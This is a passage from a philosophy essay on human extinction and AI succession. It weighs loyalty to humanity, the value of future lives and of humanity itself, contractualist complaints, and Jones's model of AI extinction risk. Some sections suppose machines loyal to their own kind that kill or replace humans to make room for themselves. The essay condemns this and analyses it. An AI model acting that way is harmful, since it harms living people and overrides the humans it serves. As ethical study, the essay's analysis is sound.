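Grau's reply about the imaginary racists is less successful. He says that Williams was describing how racism has actually worked, and had admitted that the difference didn't settle the matter. That clears Williams of a mistake, but it doesn't explain why a basic loyalty to white people would be wrong if a basic loyalty to humans is not.

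He defends the nightmare of the ideal observer with a question from *The Brothers Karamazov*. Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would create a world in which everyone was happy in the end if it required torturing one small child to death, and Alyosha says he would not. An observer who really felt all the world's suffering might react the same way, however much joy he also felt. This answers Singer's complaint that Williams had considered only suffering. Utilitarians can still reply that a good judge doesn't have to feel everything she weighs, just as a health minister can decide which of two diseases is worse without having had either.

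Cora Diamond, whose work Grau draws on, observes that we don't eat our dead. A corpse is neither conscious nor rational, so its capacities can't be what stops us. Savulescu had argued that we don't value the lives of people with severe brain damage when we disconnect their feeding tubes, and that this shows what we really care about. But a family that agrees to disconnect the tube will still hold a funeral, so Diamond's example is a good answer to Savulescu's claim about our practices. McMahan grants that such customs are hard to justify on a view like his, but asks whether this should make us doubt the view or the customs.

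Pugh and colleagues suggest a solution to the remaining problem of the imaginary racists. They hold that partiality is justified only by a valuable relationship. This would excuse a man who saves his drowning brother instead of two strangers, but not a man who saves one stranger instead of two because the one is white. Humans may have a valuable relationship because they alone share the history in which they developed language, reason and culture. The philosopher G. A. Cohen similarly thought that one reason to preserve human beings is "that they are us". We might therefore be allowed to save the human if a human and an equally capable alien were both trapped in the burning building.

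Pugh and colleagues think this partiality would be weak, and would apply only after we had met our duties to persons of every kind. They also acknowledge that Scheffler, who has defended partiality at length, doubts that it extends to humanity as a whole. Another problem with their solution is that white people could also claim a shared history. To reject that claim, we would have to judge which histories are worth valuing, and "they are us" gives us no basis for doing so.

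### Whether group loyalty is egoism on a larger scale

A sceptic may see loyalty to "us" as egoism extended to a group. In *The Evolution of Morals*, Andrew Oldenquist calls loyalty to one's children, clan or country "group egoism". He says that "because it's mine" is as fundamental a reason as "because it's me". My concern for my own interests doesn't depend on my having brown eyes or a mortgage, and I wouldn't transfer it to a stranger who fitted the same description. Similarly, the bus driver wouldn't transfer his loyalty to aliens who were cleverer and kinder than humans.

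Group loyalty also resembles ethical egoism in recommending different aims to different people. If loyalty alone is enough to justify favouring a group, a French patriot should favour France, a German patriot should favour Germany, and a white supremacist can use the same argument. Anyone who replies that morality must treat everyone alike must say which group "everyone" refers to. Oldenquist puts this as the question "Every what?", and it needs an answer because, as Gert held, impartiality is always with regard to some group.

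But the motives are different, since loyalty is a form of what Broad called self-referential *altruism*. Suppose someone has to stay aboard a spacecraft to steer it into an asteroid. A volunteer who does this out of loyalty to humanity gives up his life for people he will never meet, and it would be very odd to call him an egoist. Oldenquist himself says that group egoism can conflict with egoism, although he thinks natural selection favoured loyalty because people were safer in clans. R. E. Ewin describes loyalty as a version of altruism in *Loyalties, and why loyalty should be ignored* (1993). He adds that loyalty has no general value, and that we should ask which loyalties to encourage.

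Some apparent loyalty comes from self-interest. In *A Critique of Group Loyalty* (1998), Calhoun points out that people may seem devoted to a group when they are partly afraid of rejection or ridicule. This fear explains a cheering crowd better than it explains the bus driver, who is alone when he hears the news. At Faggella's symposium on worthy successors, people who had this fear would have had a reason to keep quiet about their loyalty to humans.

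Unselfish people can still belong to a group that treats outsiders selfishly. The farmers of a valley might share their last water with one another while diverting the river away from the town below. The townspeople could make the same complaint against them as against one greedy farmer, even though none of them is greedy. This is the best way to understand the charge that loyalty to humanity is selfish. Whether the charge is fair depends on what humans are taking and from whom, and they are not yet taking anything from machines that nobody has built.

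### If machines were loyal to machines

Machines could become the first beings on earth other than humans to appeal to loyalty to their own kind. If "they're human" is a good reason for us to put humans first, "they're machines" may be an equally good reason for machines to put machines first.

People who believe in loyalty can accept this. Two fathers on a sinking ship may each be right to want the last place in the lifeboat for his own daughter, and neither has to think the other's daughter matters less. But then humans facing machines loyal to their own kind could not accuse them of prejudice, and would gain nothing by reminding them that humans were about to die. The humans would have to appeal to something both sides could accept.

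McMahan's distinction between helping and harming might provide a basis for agreement. If loyalty never weakens the reasons against harming outsiders, machines may not kill humans to make room for other machines, just as neither father may throw the other's daughter overboard. Speaking of Research offers a different basis, arguing that aliens with moral principles would recognise us as fellow moral agents and leave us alone, even if they found our mathematics primitive. This would be a reason to respect moral agents of any species, but it would not directly protect babies, who are not yet moral agents.

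Loyalty might give humans and machines some common ground. The American philosopher Josiah Royce built an ethical theory around "loyalty to loyalty", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on loyalty. He held that people should serve their own causes in ways that encourage loyalty in others. On this view, a loyal human would have some reason to respect a machine's loyalty to its own kind. Machines may not be loyal to their own kind, though. A surgical robot and a translation program have little in common, and their designers might make both more loyal to humans than to each other.

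### Refusing to step aside

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery argues against AI succession on grounds of loyalty. She grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires biological humans. She objects to succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to other people with similar traits. She would not agree to kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She does not expect other people to prefer her family to theirs, but she thinks they can all agree that they want humanity to survive.

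Her comparison is persuasive partly because killing and sterilising people against their will is wrong even if they are strangers. Shiller rules out forced replacement and suicide, so a fairer test would be whether a couple should give up having a grandchild so that a happier, unrelated child could exist. Most people would say no, which supports Panickssery. She also says her preference is hardwired, but this doesn't justify it. People may also have an inborn wish to hurt their rivals, and most of us try to resist it.

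She makes an exception for very gradual change in which each generation comes from the last and endorses what follows. Her example is the evolution of humans from chimps, which she contrasts with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat and the llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over. The chimps disappear in both stories, but they have descendants only in the first. So her loyalty is to a line of descent, and she could accept the end of *Homo sapiens* as long as our descendants replaced it. But each generation might approve of a small change even if the first would have hated where the changes led.

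Sigal Samuel's argument in Vox is closer to Williams's. When successionists say that a more valuable species should replace us, she asks to whom it would be more valuable. Value is "always value to someone", she says, and "we're valuable to us". But she doesn't want to tie humanism to a fixed list of human traits, because humans have always been changing. For example, a farmed diet reshaped our jaws, and algorithms are now changing how we pay attention.

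A successionist can easily answer Samuel's question by saying that the machines' lives would be valuable to the machines. Her principle doesn't exclude this, and what is good for another being can give us reasons to act even when it isn't good for us. A stranger's toothache is bad for him, but it is still a reason for me to give him my aspirin. Her argument works better against someone who thinks the universe itself wants greater minds.

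Loyalty can still justify refusing to be replaced. Few people think a family must dissolve itself because another family would be happier in its house, and humans who refuse to be replaced by machines that do not yet exist are not harming anyone who exists. It is less clear how large a benefit to others they may turn down, especially if McMahan is right that loyalty to a species is weak.

But the refusal doesn't imply that the world would be worse without us. A father who saves his daughter instead of two strangers doesn't have to believe that this was the better outcome, and he may grieve for the strangers. Similarly, someone could fight Williams's aliens while admitting that their world would be happier than ours. If she also thinks the aliens would be destroying something that they themselves ought to value, she needs to say what it is, and she can't do that by appealing to her loyalty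 to humans.

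## The value of humanity and of future lives

Someone fighting Williams's aliens might say that the aliens would prevent all the good lives that humans would otherwise live. Or she might say that humanity is itself worth keeping, as a rainforest or a great cathedral is. Neither answer depends on what she stands to lose or which side she is on. If either is correct, the aliens have the same reason to spare humanity that she has to defend it.

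To test these answers, we need a case in which ending humanity leaves the living no worse off. Jonathan Glover provided one in *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977). Suppose a drug would make everybody infertile, but so happy that they did not mind being childless. Would it be wrong for everyone now alive to take it, knowing that they would be the last generation?

In this scenario, nobody would die early or suffer. The last people would not lose heart, as Scheffler predicts they would, or long for the successors that Lenman thinks each generation wants. So anyone who still objects seems to object to the empty world that follows.

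But some of our discomfort may be about the drug itself. Many people would refuse a pill that made them blissfully indifferent to their friends' deaths, and they might dislike this one for the same reason. To check, we can imagine a second drug that gives the same bliss but leaves people fertile. Someone who would let everybody take the second drug but not the first objects to the end of humanity.

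### The argument from additional lives

The simplest explanation of why it is wrong to take Glover's drug is that a great many happy people would never exist. Frick (2017) examines this explanation in *On the survival of humanity* and calls it the argument from additional lives.

1. Adding a happy life to the world makes the world better, all else equal.
2. So the more happy lives there ever are, the better, all else equal.
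3. The longer humanity survives, the more happy lives there will be.
4. So it is better if humanity survives for longer, all else equal.

If we have moral reason to make the world better, we therefore have moral reason to ensure that humanity survives, all else equal.

Frick uses "a happy life" to mean a life worth living, whatever makes it so. He includes "all else equal" because a longer human future might make the world worse in other ways, for example by greatly increasing animal suffering. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) cites the philosopher Todd May, who argues that humans torment so many animals that we should take seriously the idea that our extinction would be desirable. May could accept every step of the argument and still think that the animals' suffering outweighs the happy human lives.

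Glover, Gregory Kavka and Derek Parfit all gave early versions of the argument. Kavka compared two planets. In a case of this kind, an exploding star threatens two planets, each with a billion equally happy inhabitants, and the only rescue fleet can reach just one of them. The people on the first planet are infertile, while those on the second would have descendants for a million years. The fleet would save a billion living people either way, so if it ought to go to the second planet, the reason seems to be the descendants.

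In a better-known comparison, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asks us to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars, but he believed the second difference was very much greater. The Earth will remain habitable for perhaps another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the war that kills everyone might prevent nearly all of civilised history from happening.

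With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more than that. If we count only deaths, most people are right that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Self-interest supports the same answer, because my chance of dying is zero in peace, 99% in the first war and 100% in the second. So someone who agrees with Parfit that the last 1% matters most can't be reasoning from her own chances of survival.

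Parfit thought that people with quite different values could agree with him. Utilitarians would point to the happiness that the second war would prevent. Others would point to the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, because they think the highest achievements in these areas are still to come. But the argument from additional lives relies on the utilitarian reason, and many philosophers reject the argument's first step.

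### Whether extra happy people make the world better

A couple deciding whether to have a third child will probably think about their money, their sleep and their other two children. They may also worry about whether the child would have a painful disease. But few couples think they ought to have the child because its happiness would improve the world. The philosopher John Broome calls the idea behind this attitude the intuition of neutrality. It holds that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse if that person's well-being would be within a wide range. A miserable life is below that range, and adding someone who would have such a life does make the world worse.

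If the intuition is correct, the first step of the argument from additional lives is false. But it is hard to say what "neither better nor worse" means. In the table, the numbers measure how well each person's life goes. A life below zero is not worth living, and a dash means the person never exists.

| Population | Ann | Bob | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | – |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 |
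| S | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| T | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose first that "neither better nor worse" means "equally good". Q adds Cal to P at level 1, and R adds him at level 5. If both additions are neutral, Q and R are each as good as P, and so as good as each other. But R is better than Q, because it contains the same people and Cal's life goes much better. So a neutral addition can't be one that leaves the world equally good.

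The alternative is that P is incommensurate with both Q and R, meaning that it is neither better nor worse than either of them, nor exactly equal to them. Parfit gives the example of Einstein's and Bach's genius. Neither man seems to have been the greater genius, but they don't seem to have been exactly equal either. If they had been, one more good paper would have put Einstein ahead, and it seems that it wouldn't have. In the same way, R can be better than Q although neither is better or worse than P.

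Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". In S, Cal exists at level 5 but Ann is worse off than in P. If adding Cal is neutral and harming Ann is bad, we would expect S to be worse than P. But S is better than Q, since Ann loses only 1 and Cal gains 4. If S were worse than P, Q would have to be worse than P too, and we have said that it isn't. So the supposedly neutral addition of Cal prevents the harm to Ann from making S worse than P.

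Frick replies that the most plausible version of the intuition doesn't have to satisfy Broome's demand that neutral additions never cancel out other gains or losses. This is easier to accept because an incommensurate change is not the same as no change. One more paper by Einstein would improve his record, but it wouldn't make him a greater genius than Bach. Still, it is uncomfortable to accept that a harm to an existing person no longer makes things worse overall once a new person is added.

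Broome gives up the intuition, but he doesn't accept the argument from additional lives either. He thinks there is a single level of well-being at which an extra life is neutral, but he doesn't know what it is. If most future lives fell below it, they would make the world worse. He is inclined to think that extinction would be very bad, but says that a lot of work remains to be done in population ethics before we can be sure.

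Frick proposes that a person's well-being matters on condition that the person exists, to explain why the missing happiness of people who never exist is no loss. If Cal is going to be born, it is better that his life go well, but if he isn't, nothing has gone wrong. Promises are similar. If I promise to meet you at noon, I have a reason to be there, but I have no reason to make promises just so that I can keep them.

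The condition requires only that somebody exists, whoever it is. Frick illustrates this with two populations of the same size, (5, 3, –) and (5, –, 5). He holds that the second is better, although the person at level 3 in the first is replaced by a different person at level 5. He can therefore condemn the coal-burning generation for leaving its successors badly off without saying that it should have had more successors.

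For the same reason, neutrality alone doesn't refute Shiller. Suppose there will be a billion successors whatever we do, and we choose only whether they are humans at welfare level 3 or happy machines at level 5. If both kinds of life count, Frick's comparison seems to favour the machines. Anyone who accepts this comparison and still prefers the humans needs a reason other than how well the lives go.

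### Humanity as a thing worth keeping

Frick holds that humanity has final value, as great works of art, natural wonders and cultures do, and that sustaining it is the fitting response to that value. Mogensen explains that Frick bases this value on humanity's unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities.

People who value Picasso's *Guernica* want someone to look after it, but they don't want museums to hold as many *Guernicas* as possible. Frick thinks something similar applies to humanity, and this explains an attitude that the argument from additional lives leaves puzzling. Most people would be appalled if there were no humans after 2100, but they don't want as many people as possible to live before then. On Frick's view, they cherish humanity and want it to last.

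Not everything valuable calls for this response. Frick credits Christine Korsgaard with the observation that we can appreciate a concert without wanting it to go on indefinitely. He suggests that we savour things that are naturally brief, and cherish things, such as languages and species, that can survive for a long time if someone takes care of them. Someone who shares Lenman's doubts might say that human history is more like the concert, and that it will be good to have had it even if it ends. But human history, unlike a concert, has no planned ending. Extinction might be more like a fire that stops the concert halfway through, which would give the audience reason to regret the lost music as well as the fire.

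Frick doesn't say how much weight humanity's final value has, or exactly what it gives us reason to do. But he says we should want humanity to flourish, not merely survive, and that the reason to preserve it would presumably no longer apply if our descendants' lives were not worth living.

G. A. Cohen's view, which he calls conservatism with a small "c", is more directly about replacement. Mogensen quotes him as describing a bias towards keeping what has value over "replacing it by something of greater value". Suppose a museum could dissolve a good painting by Fra Angelico and use the pigments to make a slightly better one. Cohen would say the curators have reason to refuse, because they should value the painting itself and not just the amount of beauty in it. If humanity is valuable in this way, we have some reason to refuse Shiller's exchange even if the machines would be better than we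 are. But a bias can be outweighed, and Shiller expects the machines' lives to be much better.

Cohen distinguishes valuing a thing because of its relation to oneself, which he calls personal valuing, from valuing it for what it is, which he calls particular valuing. A widow may keep her husband's dented watch for the first reason, while a horologist keeps a rare eighteenth-century watch for the second. When Cohen says we should preserve human beings because "they are us", he seems to have personal valuing in mind, which is close to loyalty. Anyone who understands watches could share the horologist's attitude, and the aliens could value humanity in the same way.

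Mogensen thinks that philosophers have overstated the conservative case for humanity. Cohen wants to conserve only what is valuable on the whole. He would not conserve an unjust institution just because it had some charming customs. But humans commit atrocities, and often don't care when others do. Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that humanity had lost its worthy status because of the Holocaust, and that its end would no longer be a special tragedy. One might answer that the capacities Frick values survived the Holocaust, and that a child born tomorrow has no part in it. A difficulty with this answer is that the planning and cooperation that made the killing possible were human capacities too.

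Conservatives may also have reason to protect other species from us. Mogensen notes that, over the last five centuries, human activity has driven mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians extinct at rates at least as high as in earlier mass extinctions. Someone who cherished valuable things as they are would mourn the great auk as well as worry about *Homo sapiens*. But this seems a better reason to stop destroying habitats than to want humans gone, just as a museum can stop a visitor from slashing its paintings without wishing him dead.

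Mogensen has a more technical objection that applies to anyone who, like Frick, combines final value with the intuition of neutrality. Adding Cal can cancel out a benefit to Ann, just as it cancelled out a harm to her. In population T, Ann is better off than in P and Cal exists at level 1, so we would expect T to be better than P. But R is better than T, so if T were better than P, R would be too, and the intuition of neutrality implies that R is not better than P. T is therefore not better than P, despite Ann's gain. If adding people can cancel out that gain, perhaps adding generations of people can cancel out the final value of humanity, and humanity's survival would not be better overall.

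Frick could reply that Ann could have had her gain without Cal, so it makes sense to ask what adding Cal does to it, but humanity can't survive without new people. He could therefore limit neutrality to the well-being of new people, and deny that a new generation is neutral once we also count humanity's survival. He could also say that we may have a reason to preserve a valuable thing even when we can't rank the resulting worlds.

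### Fanciullo's attack on additional values

If Frick is right that humanity has final value, we still have to weigh that value against the well-being of the people who make up humanity. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that there is no principled way to do this. He objects to any view on which humanity's survival has some value beyond the welfare of future lives. He prefers the welfare aggregation view, on which the value of humanity's future is just the sum of the good and bad in the lives it contains.

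He compares four outcomes.

- A: people go on being born indefinitely, but all their lives are miserable.
- B: humanity dies out peacefully, in about 2200.
- C: people go on being born indefinitely, with lives that are all barely not worth living.
- D: people go on being born indefinitely, with lives that are all barely worth living.

Fanciullo thinks we should prefer extinction to A, and he expects defenders of final value to agree, since it would be extreme to hold that humanity is worth having no matter how wretched everyone is. He also expects them to prefer extinction to C, and D to extinction.

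He then starts from D and makes the lives barely not worth living, one at a time, until he reaches C. At some point along the way, survival stops being better than extinction. On the welfare aggregation view, this happens when the bad lives balance the good ones. Defenders of final value have to either place this point elsewhere or explain why it is the same.

Suppose the future will contain a trillion lives, each worth either 1 or –1, and the bad lives outnumber the good by two, so the total is –2. Fanciullo asks whether humanity's survival would still be better than extinction. If it isn't, he says, the final value of humanity is so small that it can't outweigh the difference between one person's life being barely good and barely bad. If it is, the final value must outweigh a total of –2 but not a total of minus a trillion. Survival must then stop being better somewhere between those totals,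 but Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose between, say, minus a thousand, minus a million and minus a billion.

Defenders could say that survival and extinction are incommensurate over a long stretch of the sequence, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal, as with the genius of Einstein and Bach. Fanciullo finds this coherent but replies that C is supposed to be definitely worse than extinction. So survival must still go from incommensurate with extinction to worse at some point, and any choice of that point looks arbitrary too.

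He concedes that the point may exist even though we can't find it, and that humanity may have the extra value. He concludes only that we should be suspicious of an idea whose implications we can't work out, especially when the welfare aggregation view always gives a clear answer.

This suspicion would extend to most comparisons between different kinds of value. Nobody can say how many jobs would justify flooding a beautiful valley, but it doesn't follow that the valley's beauty is worth nothing. And the welfare aggregation view gives clear answers only because Fanciullo stipulates the value of the lives at the start. If a woman has close friends, a job that bores her and constant back pain, we have to weigh these against each other before we can say whether her life is worth living, and there is no principled exchange rate for them either.

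His argument that final value would be tiny if it couldn't outweigh a total of –2 is also too quick. Perhaps humanity has great final value, but only as long as its members' lives are good on the whole. That value would never have to outweigh the misery of a bad future, because it would be absent from such a future. It could still matter a great deal when we decide how much to spend on deflecting an asteroid from a world where people are doing fairly well.

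Fanciullo has since moved in this direction. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), he distinguishes outright value views from conditional ones and argues that many conditional views avoid the recent objections entirely. Conditional views have problems of their own, and he ends with a further challenge they must meet. But he no longer treats the difficulty as affecting every view on which humanity has value beyond people's welfare.

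The welfare aggregation view has its own problem, which Owen Clifton raises in an abstract posted by Queen's University. Clifton observes that losing a utopian future seems terrible, whereas losing a dystopian one does not, but that a dystopia may contain more total happiness. For example, a hundred billion drab lives worth 1 each contain twice as much happiness as a billion splendid lives worth 50 each. If we think it matters much more to save the splendid future, we must be counting something besides total happiness.

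### Unfinished work and debts to the past

Jonathan Bennett didn't think the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them, but he still wanted humanity's "biological and spiritual adventure" to continue. He regarded this as a personal preference. In *Unfinished Business*, Jonathan Knutzen tries to show that it could be a reason for everyone.

Knutzen distinguishes two ways a human activity might be worth continuing. Art has no obvious end point, so we can want people to go on making it but not to complete it. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can get closer to that. He calls the value of getting closer "progress-value". If humanity ended soon, it would be like a relay team dropping out a few hundred metres into a very long race.

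This resembles Scheffler's point about cancer researchers, but Knutzen doesn't think our reason to care about humanity's future achievements depends on our having contributed to them. He says it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care mainly because of that. The retired bus driver may have contributed nothing to physics and still think it would be a shame if nobody ever found out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere.

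Knutzen also thinks the discoveries would matter for reasons beyond making people's lives better. Of two futures with equally happy people, he finds the one in which physicists complete their theory more meaningful. One worry is that this makes progress pointless. People could form a chain of lights that made a lovely pattern from space, but they would have no reason to if nobody would ever see it and nobody enjoyed taking part. Knutzen replies that science is different because it aims at something worth having. That is persuasive as long as someone is there to understand what science discovers.

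He acknowledges that his reason has limits. It wouldn't have applied to humans who had never begun any such project, and it would no longer apply if humanity ever finished its important work. It also doesn't explain why people should want more justice in the future, since we owe people a just world if they exist, but that isn't a reason for there to be people. He therefore offers it as one reason among several.

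Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard appeal to the past instead. As Fanciullo describes their argument, we would wrong people who are now dead by letting humanity end, because they made grave sacrifices for later generations and for the species, and those sacrifices are worthwhile only if those generations exist and have lives worth living. A resistance fighter, for example, might have died under torture in 1943 so that others could grow up free. If everybody took Glover's drug, we might feel that we had wasted her sacrifice.

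But millions of people have already grown up free because of her. It is hard to see why her death would be worthwhile only if people kept benefiting from it forever. Sacrifices also don't always bind later generations. If my grandfather ruined his health to keep a shop open for his descendants, I should be grateful, but I may still sell it. Knutzen is also sceptical of reasons based on past sacrifices. They may be strongest when the dead were working for something still unfinished, but then much of their force comes from the value of the work.

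### Whether it will all have been worth it

All of these arguments except the one from final value depend heavily on the future being good, and even Frick's reason no longer applies if the future is bad enough. Parfit was less certain that the future will be good than his comparison of the two wars suggests. Mogensen describes how Parfit, at the end of the last book published in his lifetime, asked whether the good in human history will be enough to outweigh the suffering. Parfit's discussion is brief and inconclusive. He leans towards yes because our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good", but Mogensen points out that this falls far short of saying that they will.

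Others are confident that the answer is no. The philosopher David Benatar thinks human lives contain so much suffering that they are not worth starting, and that it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life. He could approve of Glover's drug. Parfit thought such pessimism was fairly plausible in earlier centuries, when people could do little about disease and hunger, but that our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering.

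Mogensen denies that the intuition of neutrality makes every realistic future worse than none, as pessimists might argue. Their argument would be that happy lives count for nothing and miserable ones count against the future, and any realistic future will contain at least some miserable people. The greediness that troubled Broome suggests one reason why the conclusion might not follow. If adding happy people can stop a harm to Ann from making the outcome worse, it may do the same for the misery of some of the others born alongside them. It is a separate question whether we want a theory of value that allows this.

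### What someone with no stake could accept

Imagine an alien historian who studies Earth from a great distance. She will never meet a human or use anything humans make, and none of her plans depend on us. She learns that everyone on Earth is about to take Glover's drug.

She could think this is very bad. She might believe that happy lives make the universe better and regret that there will be no more of them here. She might cherish humanity as we would cherish a coral reef on one of Jupiter's moons, or hope that human physicists will finish what they began. She could be wrong about all of this, but she can't be selfish, because she has nothing to lose, and she can't be biased towards her own species, because she isn't human.

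Humans can accept the same arguments for the same reasons. If they do, their opposition to extinction doesn't rest on attachment to their own survival, contrary to the charge of selfishness. Some may also fear dying, but that is no objection to the arguments.

But the historian's reasons might not lead her to side with humans against machines. The argument from additional lives counts every life worth living, so if machines can have such lives, theirs count too. Frick's argument depends on capacities that machines might come to share, although Cohen's bias would still give her some reason to keep the species that already has them. *‘Humanity’* argues that whether and how we ought to prevent human extinction often depends on what we mean by "humanity", which depends on what we value about humans. Mogensen imagines a distant future with no human organisms but billions of minds running on computers,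 copied long before from human brains and still much like ours. The historian might conclude that humanity had survived if she valued it for the way its members think and feel, but she would conclude that it was extinct if she valued a particular kind of living animal.

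## What follows if only living people's interests count

Suppose the alien historian no longer sees any value in humanity or in future lives. If machines then poisoned everybody on Earth, she could still see that they had done something terribly wrong, because each victim wanted to live.

Each victim objects on her own behalf, so the objection rests on self-interest. But it is also a moral objection, which the historian can recognise even though her own life was never in danger. Contractualism, a moral theory, explains how an objection can be both self-interested and moral.

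### Principles that somebody could reasonably reject

Contractualists hold that we should act on principles we can justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. To decide whether a rejection is reasonable, we compare the burden the principle would place on that person with the burdens others would bear under the alternatives.

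The cancer patient who thinks of bribing a surgeon would benefit from a principle that let people buy a higher place on the transplant list. But the man she would push down the list could reject this principle because he might die as a result, while a list ordered by medical need would treat her no worse than anyone else. Her own wish to live still counts, and she could make the same complaint if the surgeon skipped her turn to favour a friend.

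*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) explains that Scanlon restricts the reasons people can give for rejecting a principle. The reasons must be personal, meaning they concern what the principle would do to somebody. A man can object to a quarry because the dust will make him ill, but not merely because the world will contain one fewer beautiful hill. People must also raise their complaints as individuals, so a million people who would each get a headache can't combine their complaints to outweigh the complaint of one person who would die.

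These restrictions exclude much of what made extinction seem so bad to Parfit. If the happiness of future generations matters because it would improve the world, that is an impersonal reason to prevent extinction. And even if each future person had a complaint, the enormous number of people would not make any one complaint stronger.

### Finneron-Burns on what is wrong with extinction

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, mean the loss of rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve various psychological traumas. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two reasons.

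The loss of civilisation is an impersonal reason. Once everybody is gone, nobody suffers from the lack of string quartets.

The people who would never be born are a harder case, because their lives would have been good for them and not just for the world. Finneron-Burns replies that we can wrong only people who did, do or will exist. If a couple follow a principle that allows them not to have a daughter, there is no daughter to bear a burden or be owed a justification. She also argues that existence is a precondition for having interests rather than an interest itself, so never existing can't disadvantage anyone.

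Living people have reasons to object to extinction besides the violent deaths it might involve. If Scheffler is right about how people would react to the end of humanity, the tree breeder who loses heart has a personal complaint, and so does somebody who longed for children and can't have them. A contractualist can therefore take the despair in *The Children of Men* seriously without counting the interests of people who were never born.

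But distress isn't always enough to reject a principle. A man might be deeply upset that his neighbours practise a different religion, but few contractualists would let him forbid it. If someone is upset about extinction only because he thinks an empty world is bad, counting his distress may be an indirect way of counting an impersonal reason. The complaint is stronger when extinction disrupts a person's own life, for example by making twenty years of work pointless.

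On this view, whether a way of going extinct is wrong depends on what it does to the people alive at the time. An engineered epidemic is plainly wrong. If nobody can stop an asteroid, nobody is wronged when it hits, but if a government could deflect it cheaply and didn't, everybody in its path would have a complaint. Secretly putting a sterilising drug in the water would shorten nobody's life, but people who wanted children could reject any principle that allowed it.

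If everyone freely decides to have no children, the most likely complaints come from people who dread a lonely old age or whose projects need successors. A principle that met these complaints would have to require other people to become parents. A woman who did not want a child could reject it, because an unwanted pregnancy and two decades of parenthood are a heavier burden than having no one to continue one's work. If everyone took Glover's drug willingly and felt no distress, no living person would have any complaint.

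Kaczmarek and Beard's appeal to past sacrifices in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* would give the dead a complaint even then. Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it takes to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that their argument assumes without support that people benefit from coming into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek had defended that assumption in their earlier paper.

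### Complaints on behalf of people who never exist

That paper considers several ways a possible person could have a claim on us. One starts from the idea that we can wrong people without harming them. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has still ignored the interests of the pedestrians on his route, and perhaps we ignore the interests of possible people in the same way. Finneron-Burns answers that the driver ignored a position a real pedestrian could have occupied, whereas existence isn't an interest that belongs to any such position.

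Others treat never existing as equivalent to having a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. On this view, if the couple did not create a happy daughter, they harmed her as much as if they had taken all the happiness out of her life. But this would make almost every act wrong. If a man catches a later bus, he may meet a different woman and have different children. The children he would otherwise have had could all complain, and complaints like these would rule out almost every principle.

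Beard and Kaczmarek prefer an idea from Parfit's last paper, that an outcome is in one way worse if another outcome would have benefited people more. On this view, coming into existence with a good life is good for the daughter, although it is not better for her than never existing, since she would then have had no level of well-being to compare it with. The couple who don't have her place no burden on her but deny her a benefit. Finneron-Burns had treated people's interests as interests in avoiding burdens, and Beard and Kaczmarek object that people also have an interest in receiving benefits.

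They support this by comparing the daughter with a child whose life would be nothing but agony. Most people think we have a reason not to create that child, and that the reason concerns what her life would be like for her. If existence can be bad for one possible child, it seems it can be good for another.

A defender of Finneron-Burns can reply that if we create the suffering child, she can ask us why we did it, whereas if we don't create the happy one, nobody exists to ask. This difference seems important in a theory on which morality consists of what we can justify to each other. Beard and Kaczmarek set out to show only that contractualists could recognise claims to existence. They make a good case for this, but not for the stronger claim that contractualists have to.

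Granting possible people a claim to existence would also change less than one might expect. If such claims were as strong as those of living people, the man who caught the later bus would again be open to blame, but Beard and Kaczmarek deny that they must be equally strong. If the claims are weak and don't add up across people, a trillion people who might live in the next billion years have no stronger case than one. A single claim might outweigh someone's mild dislike of having babies around, though presumably not a woman's objection to an unwanted pregnancy.

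### Killing by machines and voluntary decline

Contractualists on either side of this dispute can condemn machines that kill people to make room for themselves, and companies that knowingly build such machines, because each victim would lose the rest of her life. A conscious machine might complain that the ban on killing her deprives it of electricity that would improve its own life, but this complaint is weaker than hers, and under contractualism a billion machines could not combine such complaints to outweigh it. The victim's objection doesn't depend on humans being special, since she could make the same objection to human killers.

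This objection barely applies to the voluntary replacement that Shiller proposes, since only people distressed by the change could complain about it. Anyone who thinks that even this ending would be a great loss needs a reason based on the value of humanity or of future lives.

But contractualism doesn't support Shiller's proposal either. If Finneron-Burns is right, machines nobody has built can't complain that we failed to build them. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right, happy machines as well as happy humans might have a claim to existence, since their argument doesn't require the possible person to be human.

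### Jones on growth and extinction

People sometimes risk their lives in order to live longer. A man with a failing heart may agree to an operation that kills one patient in ten, because he will probably die within the year without it. If advanced AI could cure diseases and slow ageing, most living people might be in a similar position.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction is worth taking for the benefits of AI. In his first model, society decides how many years to run a powerful AI system. Each year raises consumption by 10% but carries a small chance that everybody dies. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, six times the average person's annual consumption. A 1% chance of death is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of a year's consumption, so 10% growth is worth the risk. A 2% chance is as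 bad as losing 12%, so society should switch the system off at once.

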